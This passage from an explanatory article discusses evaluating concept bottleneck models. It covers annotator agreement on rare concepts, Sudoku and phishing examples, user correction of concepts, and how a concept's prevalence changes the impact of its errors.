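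The labels may also be unreliable. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets most common in 123 papers on concept-based models, and classifies eight as having subjective concepts and six as having noisy labels. In the user study, two authors labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails. The team therefore left the emails out of its analysis of how concept errors affect trust.

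For rare concepts, even a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two radiologists each report a cyst in 100 of 10,000 x-rays, but only 60 of those x-rays are the same. They agree on 99.2% of all x-rays, because they agree about nearly every x-ray without a cyst. A more useful measure considers only the positives:

```
positive agreement  =  2 × (x-rays both mark) / (total marks by both)
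                    =  2 × 60 / 200  =  60%
```

A detector that perfectly copied one radiologist would have a recall of 60% when measured against the other. So low recall may reflect a vague concept rather than a poor detector. A developer can check by having two experts label the same sample, recording how often they agree, and then having them discuss their disagreements. If they still disagree, the concept probably needs a clearer definition before anyone can measure the detector properly.

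### Does only the final label matter?

When users only want correct labels, concept errors can be harmless unless they change a label. For example, if nobody sees the concepts in an automatic phishing filter, fixing its attachment detector would bring little benefit, since correct concepts would raise task accuracy by only about a point. The developer would still need to test the labels on current emails and check recall for each class.

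Final labels can also be a sensitive test of concept errors when the label depends on every concept. *Measuring What Matters* includes a task in which models check completed Sudoku boards. The 27 concepts represent whether each row, column and block is correct, and a board is valid only if all of them are. Reducing the image resolution lowered concept accuracy from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. One wrong concept can make a valid board look invalid, so such errors are likely to affect the final labels.

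The same Sudoku task suggests that concepts can be useful even if nobody reads them. The team required each model to abstain on low-confidence boards, aiming for 99% accuracy on the rest. At the higher resolution, the CBM could label 80% of the boards without help, while a black-box model could label 3%. However, Sudoku has an unusually clean rule, so the advantage may be much smaller on other tasks.

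The objection is less convincing when users see the concepts. The phishing detector would leave "attachment interaction" unmarked on 62 of the 67 emails that ask the reader to open an attachment. Even when the label is correct, a user could reasonably conclude from the missing mark that the email makes no such request. The user study gives some evidence that people use displayed concepts to judge labels, so false explanations can affect their decisions.

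If users can correct concepts, label accuracy before correction is a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. Among the robot models with rare Drents, the one with the best initial accuracy was the least accurate once every concept was correct. The developer needs to test the corrections that users are likely to make, including mistakes at a realistic rate.

Reusing a detector for another task creates a different risk. In the driving example, the car's labels were all correct, so checking them did not reveal that an ambulance with the same detector would fail to stop for pedestrians.

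Even when the task stays the same, a concept error that is harmless now can seriously reduce task accuracy if the concept becomes more common. A hard detector that never reports cysts can lower task accuracy by at most one percentage point when 1% of x-rays show a cyst, but by up to ten points at a specialist clinic where 10% do. A developer who has already measured the detector's recall can see this risk before the model moves to the clinic.
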